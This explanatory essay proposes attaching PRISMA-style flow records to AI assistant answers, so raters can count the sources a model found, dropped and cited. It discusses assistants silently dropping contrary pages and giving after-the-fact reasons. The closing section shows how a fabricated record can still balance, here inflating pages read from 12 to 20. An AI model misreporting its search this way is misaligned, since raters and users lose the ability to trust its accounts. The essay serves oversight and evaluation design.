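# PRISMA-style flow records for AI answers: counting the sources considered, dropped and used

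## PRISMA flow diagrams and how an AI assistant picks its sources

A PRISMA flow diagram shows how many items a research team found when searching for evidence, how many it excluded at each stage and why, and how many it kept. The diagram is part of a type of study called a systematic review, and is named after a reporting guideline, the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses. According to *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), more than 60,000 reports had cited the 2009 version of that guideline by August 2020, and almost 200 journals and review organisations had endorsed it. An AI assistant that searches the web also finds many sources and uses few of them. One proposal is to attach the same kind of count to each of its answers.

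A systematic review finds, selects and appraises the research on one clearly stated question, using methods that the reviewers describe explicitly. If they also pool the numbers statistically, that part is a meta-analysis. People do not usually review research this way. Greenhalgh (1997), in *How to read a paper*, compared the typical medical review to a student essay whose writer looks for passages that support a theory and ignores the rest. Her example is Linus Pauling, the Nobel-winning chemist, who quoted the medical literature selectively in support of vitamin C. When Paul Knipschild and his colleagues searched that literature systematically, they found one or two trials that strongly suggested the vitamin prevents colds, and far more that showed no benefit.

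Pauling was partly right. *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine* cites pooled trials in which regular supplements shortened adults' respiratory infections by 7.7%, and others in which they halved the incidence of colds among people under heavy physical stress. But a reader who sees only the favourable quotations cannot tell which parts of the case will hold up.

Informal selection has done worse damage than that. *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, by Drummond Rennie and Iain Chalmers in the James Lind Library, describes a 1992 study in which Elliott Antman and colleagues compared 30 years of expert advice on treating heart attacks with what a running meta-analysis of the trials would have shown at each date. No more than half of the experts recommended clot-dissolving drugs, even for specific indications, until 13 years after the trials could have shown that the drugs work.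 Presumably few of these experts meant to hide anything, but they picked their studies informally and their readers could not see how.

### The boxes of the diagram

The current PRISMA template dates from 2020 and runs from top to bottom. The first box in the main column, "records identified", gives the number of entries that the team's searches of databases and study registers returned. The box beside it, "records removed before screening", has three lines: duplicates, records that automation tools marked as ineligible, and records that the team removed for other reasons.

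The remaining records are counted as "records screened". Someone reads each title, and usually the abstract, and moves the clearly irrelevant records into "records excluded". The team then tries to get the full documents for the rest. "Reports sought for retrieval" is the number it tried to get, and "reports not retrieved" is the number it failed to get. *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen and Page, 2022) mentions mundane reasons for failure, such as journals that no library could supply, authors who never replied and broken links.

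The team then reads the documents it was able to get and enters their number under "reports assessed for eligibility". Reports that fail the review's criteria go into an exclusions box, with the main reasons, such as the wrong study design or the wrong group of patients. The last box shows the number of studies in the review and, on a separate line, the number of reports that describe them.

A second column covers items the team found by other routes, such as websites, organisations and the reference lists of papers it already had. This column has no screening box, so it runs straight from records identified to reports sought. Rethlefsen and Page put an ordinary Google search in this column.

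*PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) reprints a passage from a review that started with 1,333 database records. After removing duplicates, the reviewers screened 1,092 records, read 34 documents in full and included six papers. Each stage should account for everything passed on from the stage before, so a reader can work out by subtraction that 241 records were duplicates, 1,058 dropped out between screening and full reading, and 28 documents were excluded after full reading. The reviewers then checked the references of the included papers, and later documents that cited those papers, and found nothing more that qualified. The passage gives no count for that second search.

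### Records, reports and studies

The boxes in a PRISMA flow diagram count records first, then reports, then studies, and a reader who misses the change of unit will misread the totals. In their glossary, Page and colleagues define a record as the title or abstract of a document as it appears in a database or on a website, a report as the document itself, and a study as the investigation, such as a clinical trial with a defined group of participants.

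Suppose that the investigators in one trial publish their three-month results in one paper and their two-year results in another. That makes one study and two reports. If two databases each index both papers, a search of the two databases returns four records. The review team removes two as duplicates, screens two, obtains and reads two reports, and includes one study. Four has become one, and the team has not rejected anything. (Only records of the same document are duplicates. Two similar abstracts that a researcher sent to two conferences remain two records.)

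Even review authors make mistakes when reporting counts of studies and reports. Rethlefsen and Page describe flow diagrams whose authors assessed fifty reports, excluded forty and included eight studies. Two reports seem to be missing because two of the eight studies each appeared in two reports, which the authors had not stated. The 2020 template has separate lines for studies and reports because of cases like this.

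### What authors must disclose about selection

Under item 16a of the 27-item PRISMA checklist, authors describe the results of the search and selection, from the number of records identified to the number of studies included, "ideally using a flow diagram". According to Page and colleagues, the diagram lets readers follow how the number of records fell, helps later teams estimate how much work a similar review will take, and lets anyone who repeats the search compare their count for each database with the original.

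Under item 16b, authors cite the studies that might seem to belong in the review but were excluded, and explain each exclusion. The model example, from a review of drug-eluting balloons for arteries that have narrowed again inside a stent, lists seven excluded studies by name. One tested the right kind of balloon, but on narrowing that was not inside a stent. Another compared its patients with a historical group instead of a concurrent one. Page and colleagues also consider it useful to list potentially relevant studies whose full text the review team could not get.

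A sceptical reader who is told only that 28 papers were excluded has no basis for disputing those decisions. If the review names an excluded trial and gives the reason, the reader can look up the trial and disagree. A proposal to copy the diagram for AI answers could include only the counts in item 16a, which would be easy, or also the named exclusions and reasons in item 16b.

### From QUOROM to PRISMA 2020

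The PRISMA flow diagram grew out of concern about poor reporting. In 1987 Cynthia Mulrow examined 50 review articles from four leading medical journals and found that none met all eight of her scientific criteria. In October 1996 thirty epidemiologists, clinicians, statisticians, editors and researchers met in Chicago to set a standard for reporting meta-analyses of randomised trials, which they called QUOROM (Quality of Reporting of Meta-analyses). *Improving the quality of reports of meta-analyses of randomised controlled trials* (Moher, Cook and colleagues, 1999) presented the standard with a checklist and the first version of the flow diagram. Authors were to fill in the numbers of trials identified, included and excluded, with the reasons for exclusion.

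The QUOROM diagram counted trials, but a search returns database entries. These entries lead to articles, which may each cover several studies or only part of one. Moher, Liberati and colleagues (2009), in *Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*, give this as the reason for redrawing the chart in four phases: identification, screening, eligibility and inclusion. They also renamed the guideline PRISMA, partly so that it would cover systematic reviews without a meta-analysis.

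According to Rethlefsen and Page, many authors filled in the 2009 chart's box for records from "other sources" with only the items that met the criteria, so the chart left out everything from those sources that they had looked at and rejected. The 2020 template gives these sources their own column, from identification to the end. It also has the line for automation tools, because by then software could do part of the screening, and Page and colleagues want authors to show how many records a human excluded and how many a machine did. Item 16b was also new in 2020, as was the requirement to report full search strategies for every database, register and website, rather than for just one database as in the 2009 checklist.

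Not much evidence supports the diagram. Moher and colleagues found supporting research for eight of the 1999 checklist items, but not for the item on trial flow. The team behind the 2020 revision surveyed 110 methodologists and editors about the checklist but did not ask them about the diagram, as Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Updating guidance for reporting systematic reviews*. The team also did not search systematically for studies of what goes wrong when authors leave an item out, because it assumed that few existed. The diagram is therefore based mostly on the judgement of people who write and edit reviews for a living, which is respectable support but much weaker than a test showing that readers who see the diagram judge reviews better.

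Page and colleagues say that nobody should use PRISMA 2020 to assess the conduct or methodological quality of a review, and that other tools exist for that purpose. Moher and colleagues said much the same of the 2009 checklist. This warning matters for anyone who wants to give graders a version of the diagram.

### How an AI assistant finds and cites sources

The AI assistants discussed here are language models, which are programs that generate text, connected to a search tool. When a request calls for outside information, the model writes one or more search queries. The search software runs them and returns a list of hits, each usually with a title, a web address and a snippet, which is a few lines of text from the page. The model uses these to choose which pages to request in full. It may then search again with better terms. Finally, it writes an answer and cites a few of the pages, usually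 with links.

In an invented but ordinary example, a model is asked whether vitamin C prevents colds. It issues four queries and gets ten hits for each, forty in all. Twelve are repeats, which leaves 28 different pages. The model passes over 21 of these after seeing only the title and snippet. It tries to open the other seven, but one fails to load. It gets the text of the remaining six and cites three of them in its answer.

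An AI assistant's search resembles a review team's work, with hits corresponding to records and opened pages to reports. But a review team is supposed to fix its criteria in advance, and two people often screen the same records independently. The assistant has usually written down no criteria, and it may not record why it opened one page and not another. It also works mostly on the open web, which the diagram covers in its second column, and even careful human teams find it hard to say what they looked at there.

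The user sees the answer and the three links. Some products also show the queries or a panel of pages the assistant consulted, but the user cannot count on either. In this example, 25 of the 28 pages are dropped sources, which the assistant found or opened but did not use in the answer. All 25 may have been junk, or one may have been a large trial that contradicts the answer's second paragraph.

### What a rater sees and does

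The raters who grade such answers face the same gap. A rater is a person, or a model standing in for one, who scores AI answers for the developer or an outside evaluator. In a typical task, the rater gets a question, one or two answers, and written instructions to judge accuracy, completeness, clarity, and whether the citations support the claims. The rater then gives a score or picks the better answer. Evaluators use the scores to compare systems. Developers also use them to train a model to produce more of the kind of answer that raters prefer, often with the help of a second model that has learned to predict the ratings. The scores can therefore do little to correct a habit that raters cannot detect.

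A diligent rater of the vitamin C answer can catch a made-up or misread source by opening the three links and checking that each page supports the sentence it is attached to. This check does not catch selective quotation like Pauling's, where every quotation may be genuine and the fault lies in what the writer left out. To find that fault, the rater would have to repeat the search, but few rating tasks allow enough time for that, and the new search might not return the same pages.

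The proposal is therefore for the assistant to supply a flow record with its answer. Modelled on the PRISMA diagram, the record would give the numbers of sources the assistant identified, removed, screened, opened, dropped and used. For the vitamin C answer, the rater would see that the three links came from 28 different pages, and that the assistant also had the text of three pages it did not cite. As in a systematic review, the counts would have to add up from one stage to the next, and a rater could check them in a minute without knowing anything about vitamin C.

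Whether that minute is worthwhile depends on two questions. The first is whether the arithmetic is a useful check, which requires that the counts sometimes fail to add up, that raters notice, and that these failures indicate a problem with the answer. The second is how much the record leaves out about the assistant's choice of sources even when every count adds up.

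## The case for attaching a flow record to each answer

Most of the numbers in a flow record are available by the time an assistant finishes its answer, because the search software handles every query, hit and page request, including requests that fail. If the software logs these, a short program can count them, and nobody has to trust the model's account of its own search. The model has to supply only its reasons for dropping pages. The proposal is strongest when the record takes its counts from the log and gives the model's stated reason for each page it opened and then dropped.

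### The boxes filled in for one answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a heat pump would lower the heating bill in a draughty old house. The assistant answers that it usually would and links to five pages. The table matches each PRISMA box to a step of the search and gives the counts for this invented answer.

| PRISMA box | Step in the AI search | Count (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Records identified | Hits that the search software returned, over all queries | 60 |
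| Records removed before screening | Repeat hits for the same page | 14 |
| Records screened | Different pages whose title and snippet the model read | 46 |
| Records excluded | Pages dropped on the title and snippet | 31 |
| Reports sought for retrieval | Pages the model tried to open | 15 |
| Reports not retrieved | Pages that failed to load | 3 |
| Reports assessed for eligibility | Pages whose text the model read | 12 |
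| Reports excluded, with reasons | Pages dropped after reading | 7 (4 outdated, 2 off topic, 1 unreliable) |
| Studies and reports included | Pages used in the answer | 5 |

Some details of the template would also suit an assistant's record. Under PRISMA, review teams are supposed to report the number of records from each database where they can, and an assistant's record could give the number of hits for each query. The template separates human from automated exclusions. The assistant's record could instead separate pages that the software filtered out, for instance because their site is blocked, from pages that the model skipped. The template's last box fits less well, because two of the five heat pump pages might describe the same study.

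### What a rater learns from the counts

A second answer could have the same text and the same five links, but a record showing six hits, one duplicate, five pages opened and five used. For that answer, the model used the first five distinct pages it found, while for the original it chose five pages out of 46. Without the records, a rater couldn't tell the wide search from the narrow one.

The width of the search matters even more when an answer reports that something does not exist. Weiss (2026), in *AI Deep Research and Why the Old School Has Closed*, warns that an AI tool that reports finding no evidence may have missed the right database, language, archive or paywalled source. He advises researchers to look over the search trail when the tool provides one. Such an answer may have no links to check, so a rater has little besides the flow record to judge it by. A finding of "no evidence"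 is much weaker after eight hits from one query than after 300 hits from twenty queries.

The counts also show how many sources were lost at each stage. Of the 41 pages that the heat pump answer did not use, the model dropped 31 after seeing only a title and a few lines of text. That may be sensible, since a search about heat pumps will return many pages of advertising. The three pages that failed to load are more worrying. If one of them reported a government field trial, the answer may lack the best evidence on the question, and a reader could not tell this from the five working links.

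A rater may also want to know which four pages were dropped as outdated. Energy prices change quickly, so the rater might accept that reason for a page about prices, but a measurement of how a heat pump performs in a draughty house goes out of date more slowly. A list of the dropped pages, like the one in PRISMA's item 16b, would identify them, and seven pages are few enough to list under an answer.

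### The argument from the economics of disclosure

Economists have studied when an audience should treat a speaker's silence as a bad sign. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the classic result separately in 1981. Suppose a seller has a test score for a product, equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 5. The seller can keep the score private but cannot lie about it. Buyers know the score exists and pay what they expect the product to be worth.

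A seller with a score of 5 publishes it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 4, and 2.5 on average, so sellers with a 4 or a 3 do better by publishing too. The average among the silent sellers then drops to 1.5, so the seller with a 2 also publishes. Only the seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has the lowest score.

Real firms are less forthcoming than this. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the firm's future earnings. His explanation is that investors cannot be sure the manager has the information. In the example, suppose that half of all sellers never had their product tested, and that buyers cannot tell which half. An untested product is worth 3 on average. Sellers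 with a 1 or a 2 can now stay silent and pass for untested, and buyers will value a silent seller's product at about 2.6, well above what a product with a 1 is worth.

A rater who reads an answer with three supporting links and none opposing is in the position of Dye's investors. The rater can't tell whether the model read only three pages, which all agreed, or read ten and dropped the seven that disagreed.

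A small calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose the rater initially thinks the answer's main claim is as likely to be true as false. Each page the model reads has a 70% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false, independently of the other pages. The model cites every page that supports the claim and drops the rest. The rater sees three citations.

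| What the rater knows | Chance of exactly three supporting pages if the claim is true | The same chance if the claim is false | How likely the claim now is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model read 3 pages | 34.3% | 2.7% | 93% |
| The model read 10 pages | 0.9% | 26.7% | 3% |
| It read 3 or 10, with equal probability | 17.6% | 14.7% | 55% |

The last column is the second number divided by the sum of the second and third. Without a count, the rater has to give both answers the same 55%, which is far too high for the answer that left out seven contrary pages and too low for the one whose sources all agreed.

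The 3% comes from counting all seven dropped pages as evidence against the claim, which is harsh. The model may instead cite three supporting pages whenever it has at least three, to keep the answer short. Ten pages will include at least three supporting ones 99.8% of the time if the claim is true and 61.7% of the time if it is false, so on this assumption the claim is about 62% likely. Even a rater who thinks the model dropped pages only for brevity should therefore trust three citations out of ten pages much less than three out of three.

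If all seven dropped pages were about something else, the rater is back at 93%. The record therefore has to give the reasons for dropping pages along with the count. The count shows the rater that the model has seven more pages to account for, and the rater can check the reasons it gives by opening a page or two.

The argument fits assistants less well than sellers. A language model has no share price to protect, and it may drop contrary pages without anything like an intention to hide them. But if raters give one-sided and well-supported answers the same score, training on those scores does not push the model towards well-supported answers. The argument also assumes that the seller cannot lie about the score. An assistant comes close to meeting this condition only if its counts come from a retrieval log rather than the model's memory.

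An accurate count also moves the rater only partway from Dye's case to Grossman's and Milgrom's, in which buyers know exactly what kind of information the seller holds. A rater with a flow record knows how many pages the model read but can only guess at their contents.

### Review software that already keeps the record

Software for systematic reviews has kept records like this for a while. Elicit, a company that sells AI research software, announced in May 2026 that its systematic review tool supports PRISMA 2020. The tool screens up to 40,000 papers and stores a reason and a supporting quotation for every screening decision. Users can export the flow diagram with the report and the search strategies. Elicit's product page, *Systematic Literature Reviews*, advertises a PRISMA flow diagram in the methods section of every report. Paperguide's *Run rigorous, auditable systematic reviews with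 PRISMA reporting* advertises a similar tool, with a mode where the AI makes the screening decisions and a named person confirms each stage.

In its announcement, Elicit also objects to copying the diagram elsewhere, arguing that PRISMA can't simply be added to an output because "it's a property of the process that produced it". Elicit has a product to sell, but the point is fair. An assistant that never set any criteria cannot really say that a page failed them, and a reason it writes down afterwards may be a rationalisation. The objection applies much less to the other boxes, since whether a page loaded, for example, doesn't depend on having a protocol.

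*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how a flow record is made. In this system, several language-model agents share the work of a review under a researcher's direction. The search tool saves the query, settings, counts and errors separately for each of three databases. A model then reads each title and abstract, writes one sentence naming the rule that decided the case, and picks one of five labels, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". Only the two "exclude" labels remove a record, and if the call to the model fails, the record stays in.

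The system also checks the reasons to a limited extent. The model has to quote the words in the title or abstract that led to its decision, and the software looks for the quotation. If the software cannot find the words, or cannot match the rule to one on the researcher's list, it flags the exclusion for a human, but the record stays excluded in the meantime. Xue and colleagues point out that a genuine quotation can still be a poor reason, but the check catches reasons that a model has made up outright.

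The system was tried on two complete reviews of language models, one in biomedicine and one in human–computer interaction. The biomedical search returned 3,000 records, of which 1,705 passed screening. The system failed to obtain 336 of those papers and to extract data from another seven. It read the remaining 1,362 and excluded 21, which left 1,341. The other review started with 2,241 records and ended with 752 studies, after 153 papers could not be retrieved and 75 were excluded on full reading.

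The biomedical diagram shows that the system could not get about a fifth of the papers that passed screening, while full reading removed fewer than 2% of those it did get. If paywalled papers differ from free ones, their absence could skew the review, though Xue and colleagues did not measure how many of the missing papers were paywalled. The diagram lets readers ask about this gap, which a list of the 1,341 included studies would not have revealed.

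The stated reasons were also useful. A researcher inspected 22 screening decisions in each review and reinstated four excluded records in one and three in the other, including evaluations of language models on medical exams. These reversals can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the inspections covered flagged records and selected samples, but they show that a person who can see what a model excluded, and why, will sometimes overrule it. The researcher was running the review and knew the subject, so a rater with a few minutes per answer may do less well.

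### Proposed reporting rules

Several groups have drafted rules for reviewers who use AI. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) proposes a 16-item checklist to accompany PRISMA 2020. The twelfth item is the closest to a flow record. Under it, reviewers report how many records, reports and judgements were processed by AI, by humans and by both, and how automation changed the flow of records through the review.

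The checklist grew out of an analysis of 888 papers on automating reviews. Among those published since 2023, 38.0% of the papers about software products reported no evaluation of the software, compared with 9.3% of those about language models. So people are adopting ready-made tools without giving readers much evidence of how well they work. Zabaleta and Lin also grade workflows by how much technical detail authors should disclose. The fourth of their five levels covers a single AI agent that retrieves documents. At that level, authors should describe the retrieval sources, the agent's actions and how it handled failures. An assistant's retrieval log would contain much of this information.

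Their checklist is not an official PRISMA extension, and they have not yet tested it with users. They say it is not meant to certify the quality or safety of a workflow, and PRISMA carries a similar warning.

Four related proposals deal with AI and systematic reviews. PRISMA-trAIce, from 2025, has authors identify their AI tools, explain how humans and AI worked together, and report the tools' performance and limitations. L-PRISMA covers the use of generative AI in screening and summarising, PRISMA-DFLLM the use of models fine-tuned for one field, and PRISMA-AI reviews whose subject is AI in healthcare. All four are for people who write systematic reviews, so they don't help someone who asks an assistant about heat pumps.

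### Whether ordinary answers carry a record

The nearest thing to a flow record for an ordinary question comes from Consensus, an AI search service for academic papers that takes questions in plain language. Tay (2025) reviewed the service for academic librarians in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* and found that Deep Search, the slowest of the modes a user can choose, draws what he calls a "PRISMA-like flow diagram".

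In Tay's example, the software ran 20 queries and got 1,004 hits, then found 43 more papers by following citations. It removed 333 papers that were duplicates or had no abstract, which left 714. It then removed 141 for low relevance, which left 573. The answer drew on the top 50. Tay could click on each stage and see the queries.

This diagram is effectively a flow record, attached to an answer that took less than ten minutes. Its weak spot is the last step, where a ranking formula that users cannot inspect cuts 573 papers to 50. The diagram gives reasons for the earlier, smaller cuts of 333 and 141 papers. Tay asks what happens if the paper ranked 51st was the critical one. He also repeated some searches a few minutes apart and got slightly different rankings, although the top 10 to 20 papers overlapped strongly.

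Wiesbauer (2026), in *How to use Consensus to do a medical research review (FAST!)*, demonstrates the same mode on the question of whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. Deep Search identified 1,026 studies, screened 439, judged 393 eligible and included 50. He had first put the question to the faster Pro mode, which draws on up to 20 papers. Pro mode gave much the same answer, but his walkthrough of that answer doesn't mention these counts. So users in a hurry, who are probably the least likely to check anything, seem to get no flow record.

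Even Deep Search may no longer always supply a flow diagram. Its reports used to follow a single structure, but in June 2026 Consensus (2026) announced that users could change that structure through their prompts. A reading list or a table of collaborators may well come without the diagram. Undermind, a competitor that Tay rates more highly as a search tool, shows users almost nothing of its search process.

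General assistants show less than Consensus does. Google's help page *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes an editable research plan, a choice of sources and an exportable report, but no counts by stage or reasons for leaving a source out. Cottrill Research's *Assessing Gemini Deep Research With 2.5 Pro* describes the running commentary on the search as helpful, and one exported report ended with a list of 74 sources, but the list included only those cited in the report. *ReviewPilot* and Elicit's announcement state that general tools like this do not document what they exclude. Both come from people offering an alternative, but Google's description gives no reason to doubt them.

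Reports from AI research tools leave out much of what the search found. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) compared reports from Google's and OpenAI's research tools and noted that both go through many relevant sources, but Google's often leaves many of them unmentioned. The comparison covered only a few reports, and both companies have updated their tools since.

ChatGPT's research mode lists sources in a panel, which can include pages unrelated to the task. In *Deep Research sourcing unrelated random Ads*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes restricting a task to one Google Drive folder and then finding unrelated websites in the panel. The panel let the user see that the search had gone outside the folder, but a plain list of pages doesn't show whether the model opened those sites, ignored them or relied on them. A flow record would at least show the stage each site reached.

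Some research systems come closer to a flow record. *MIRA* (2026) presents an agent that writes illustrated reports. Each report begins with a card that includes the number of source pages and ends with a log of every automatic check on the draft. The page count includes pages that supplied only an image and are not listed in the references, but it excludes pages that the agent looked at and rejected.

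The system in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) keeps a numbered registry of every web address its agents verified. The study's human raters used this registry, along with the agents' plan and notes, to judge whether each sentence in the system's reports was faithful and correctly cited. So researchers have already given human raters part of a retrieval record, although for a different purpose and without the rejected pages.

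A record of rejected pages can be simple. *R0049/2026-03-31/Q003-S02* (2026), a search log from a personal research project, lists each rejected result with a short reason, such as "Product announcement" or "News coverage". Anyone who thinks a rejected page was relevant can follow its link and read it. But one row reads "Multiple Perplexity 2026 guides", with "Various" in place of a web address, so readers can't tell how many pages to subtract.

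## The counting identity as a test of consistency

The counting identity is the rule that every item entering a stage is either dropped there or passes to the next. If a log entry covers an unknown number of pages, the counts for the whole search can't be checked against this rule. Most of the examples here come from reviews, because few assistants publish counts to check.

### Four equations for eleven boxes

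The main column of the PRISMA template has eleven numbers, if we add the counts for databases and registers together and ignore the number of studies for now. Four equations link them.

| Equation | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Removal | screened = identified − duplicates − automation removals − other removals |
| Screening | sought = screened − excluded records |
| Retrieval | assessed = sought − not retrieved |
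| Eligibility | included reports = assessed − excluded reports |

The invented heat pump record satisfies all four: 60 − 14 = 46, 46 − 31 = 15, 15 − 3 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5.

The residual of an equation is the reported count on the left minus the result of the subtraction on the right. If the heat pump record gave 42 pages screened instead of 46, the removal equation would have a residual of −4, meaning that four pages were unaccounted for between boxes. A positive residual means that the reported count includes items that the earlier counts don't account for. A record is balanced when all its residuals are zero.

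The list of exclusion reasons gives another equation, since the counts under each reason must add up to the number of excluded reports. This works only if each report is listed under a single reason. Page and colleagues ask for the primary reasons, but a team may list one paper under both "wrong design" and "wrong patients". The total will then exceed the number of excluded reports, although nothing is missing.

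The template's second column has no screening box. *PRISMA2020* (Haddaway et al., 2022) describes free software that draws the diagram from a table of counts, and that table has no line for duplicates in this column either. Read literally, the template therefore requires the number of reports sought in this column to equal the number of records identified. Someone who looks at 50 website hits and dismisses 45 at a glance has nowhere to record the 45. The retrieval equation is the same as in the main column. The columns meet in the last box, so included reports must equal assessed minus excluded reports, summed over both columns.

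Some diagrams merge the two streams before screening instead. Schematex's *PRISMA 2020 count consistency*, a note published with a diagramming tool, gives an invented example in which 1,234 database records minus 254 duplicates plus 56 records from other methods equals 1,036 screened. Software that checks the counts has to account for the layout. The official layout keeps those 56 records out of the screening box, so a checker written for it would report a residual of 56 where nothing is wrong.

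Adding the four equations of the main column together cancels screened, sought and assessed, which each appear once on the left and once on the right. What remains is a single line:

identified = duplicates + automation removals + other removals + excluded records + not retrieved + excluded reports + included reports

In words, every record has exactly one outcome. This collapsed form is easier to understand than the four equations, but it is a weaker test because it can't reveal a misprint in the number of records screened, sought or assessed.

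### The equations applied to a real run

Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *PARIS*, describe a system in which one language model, the conductor, directs 15 specialised agents through a literature review, from the research question to a draft manuscript. The agents exchange work only as saved files, and the process is supposed to stop three times for a human decision. In Run 1, in October 2026, the system reviewed studies of how AI chatbots affect university students' learning.

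The system identified 488 records, removed 100 duplicates, screened 388 and excluded 238. It assessed 150 for eligibility, excluded 50 and included 100. The diagram had no boxes for reports sought or not retrieved, so the screening and retrieval equations merge into one, assessed = screened − excluded records. All three remaining equations hold:

- 488 − 100 = 388
- 388 − 238 = 150
- 150 − 50 = 100

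In the collapsed form, 100 + 238 + 50 + 100 = 488.

The smaller counts in the paper are also consistent with the totals. The first round of searching produced 240 records, of which 192 were distinct, and the second produced 248, of which 196 were new, leaving 48 + 52 = 100 duplicates. An agent called the curator rejected 86 records in the first round and 152 in the second, which gives the total of 238. The 50 later exclusions consist of 27 and 20 borderline records from the two rounds, plus three papers that the conductor excluded after a second look. Inventing all of these counts as well would take more care than inventing only seven totals that balance.

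This is partly due to a rule that Cruz and colleagues added after they noticed count errors. The conductor must get the final counts by recounting the decision log, which lists the decision on each record, and may not copy them from the curator's summary. In Run 1 it recounted at every step, and the counts stayed the same from one curation file to the next. The model that conducted the run also described it for the paper, so readers have good reason to want the saved files, which Cruz and colleagues say they will release later.

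### What one wrong number does

The table changes one figure of Run 1 at a time and gives the residuals that result.

| Altered figure | Removal | Screening and retrieval, merged | Eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified: 498 instead of 488 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicates: 90 instead of 100 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Screened: 398 instead of 388 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Excluded records: 283 instead of 238 | 0 | +45 | 0 |
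| Assessed: 140 instead of 150 | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Excluded reports: 60 instead of 50 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Included: 110 instead of 100 | 0 | 0 | +10 |

Every box appears in at least one equation, so a single wrong number always leaves a residual, even if it is off by only one. This is also true of the full eleven-box template, where screened, sought and assessed each appear in two neighbouring equations. An error in one of these three numbers leaves equal and opposite residuals in both of its equations.

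If only one number is wrong, the pattern of residuals helps to locate it. In the full template, a failure of the screening equation alone suggests an error in the count of excluded records, and a failure of the retrieval equation alone suggests an error in the count of reports not retrieved. The size of a residual can also help. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so the residual of 45 in the table suggests that somebody typed 283 for 238.

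When only the removal equation fails, the error is harder to locate, because overcounting the records identified, undercounting duplicates, and undercounting either other kind of removal all leave the same residual. One filled-in copy of the PRISMA template, hosted by Springer Nature, has 268 records identified, 54 duplicates, zeros for the other two kinds of removal, and 209 records screened. Subtraction gives 214, so the residual is −5. The next two equations hold (209 − 192 = 17, and all 17 reports were available), which suggests that 209 is right and an earlier count is wrong. There may have been 59 duplicates, or somebody may have removed five records for another reason and left that line at zero, but the diagram alone doesn't show what happened.

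An error in the eligibility equation is easier to trace if the authors list their reasons. The review *Digital transformation in education* went from 1,200 records to 60 reports without a slip. Its authors then excluded "fifteen" reports, five for study design, six for population and seven for the intervention, and included 42 studies. But 60 − 15 is 45, and the three reasons sum to 18. Both mismatches disappear if "fifteen" should have been eighteen. (It is possible that three reports had two reasons each and that 45 reports described 42 studies, but this needs two coincidences.)

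Sometimes so much is wrong that the residuals are no guide. *A systematic review of the hybrid machine learning models*, which covers software for finding brain tumours in medical images, gives these counts:

| Box | Reported | By subtraction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 628 | 979 − 402 = 577 | +51 |
| Sought | 72 | 628 − 537 = 91 | −19 |
| Assessed | 49 | 72 − 54 = 18 | +31 |
| Included reports | 27 | 49 − 49 = 0 | +27 |

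One wrong box can account for two failures only if they are neighbours and their residuals sum to zero. The same applies to correcting several boxes in a row, because the residuals they share must also sum to zero. No run of neighbouring residuals does so here, so at least four of the eleven numbers are wrong. Many different sets of four could account for the failures.

### Whether software should repair a mismatch

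A program that finds a mismatch can ignore it, correct it silently or report it. Schematex argues for reporting. In its example, a user enters 1,050 records screened, but the other boxes give 1,036. If the program silently changes the number to 1,036, the diagram no longer matches the review's own data. If it silently accepts 1,050, it draws a neat diagram that contains an error. A useful message would name the conflicting fields and show the equation they should satisfy.

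This seems right to me only as far as it can be shown, and the education review shows it well.

A program that recomputes the lower boxes from the upper ones would keep the wrong "fifteen" and change the correct 42 to 45. The record would then balance, so nobody would check it again.

PRISMAstatement, an older package for the 2009 chart, also reports mismatches without correcting them. According to its documentation on R-universe, studies "shouldn't just disappear" between steps, but the package only warns about this because authors may have made extra exclusions that they explain in a caption. The package's test file, *test prisma*, includes a chart with 260 full texts, 19 exclusions and 240 studies left, which leaves one item missing. The package has to issue a warning for this chart, and it has to stop with an error if someone enters the numbers 1 to 9 in order.

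The case for reporting residuals is even stronger for AI answers, because a rater who receives only repaired records will never see a residual and so can't use the check. If a retrieval log exists, the software can recount from it and show the new number beside the old one.

### Why studies need not equal reports

The eligibility equation counts reports, but many diagrams end with a number of studies. In the example from Rethlefsen and Page, 50 reports assessed minus 40 excluded leaves ten reports, which cover eight studies. A reader who sees only the eight cannot tell whether two studies had an extra report each or two reports were lost.

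There can also be more studies than reports, because one report may describe several studies. The brain tumour review has 31 studies in 27 reports, and those counts may well be correct. So comparing the number of studies with the number of reports can't prove an error, whichever is larger. A list showing which report belongs to which study would show whether the counts are correct.

The counts in Schematex's example are inconsistent. It subtracts 191 excluded reports from 214 assessed and enters the result as 23 studies. Both figures count reports, so 23 reports should remain, but the diagram gives 25 reports of those studies, with a note that this "is not an arithmetic error". The two extra reports are unexplained. Schematex counts this stage as a pass because it compares reports with studies.

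An assistant's record can avoid the problem by counting pages at every stage. If two of the five heat pump pages describe the same field trial, the record can add on a separate line that the five pages cover four studies.

### How a wrong record can balance

The record has eleven numbers linked by four equations, so a writer can choose seven of them freely. These could be the figures for records identified, the three kinds of removal, excluded records, reports not retrieved and excluded reports. As long as no subtraction gives a negative result, the writer can compute the other four, and the record will balance whether or not the seven figures are true. Adding reasons for exclusion doesn't prevent this. Three reasons add three numbers but only one equation, which raises the number of free choices from seven to nine.

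Suppose an assistant read 12 pages about heat pumps, and the record should make it look like 20. Four boxes have to change:

| Box | True count | Inflated count |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped on title and snippet | 31 | 23 |
| Tried to open | 15 | 23 |
| Read | 12 | 20 |
| Dropped after reading | 7 | 15 |

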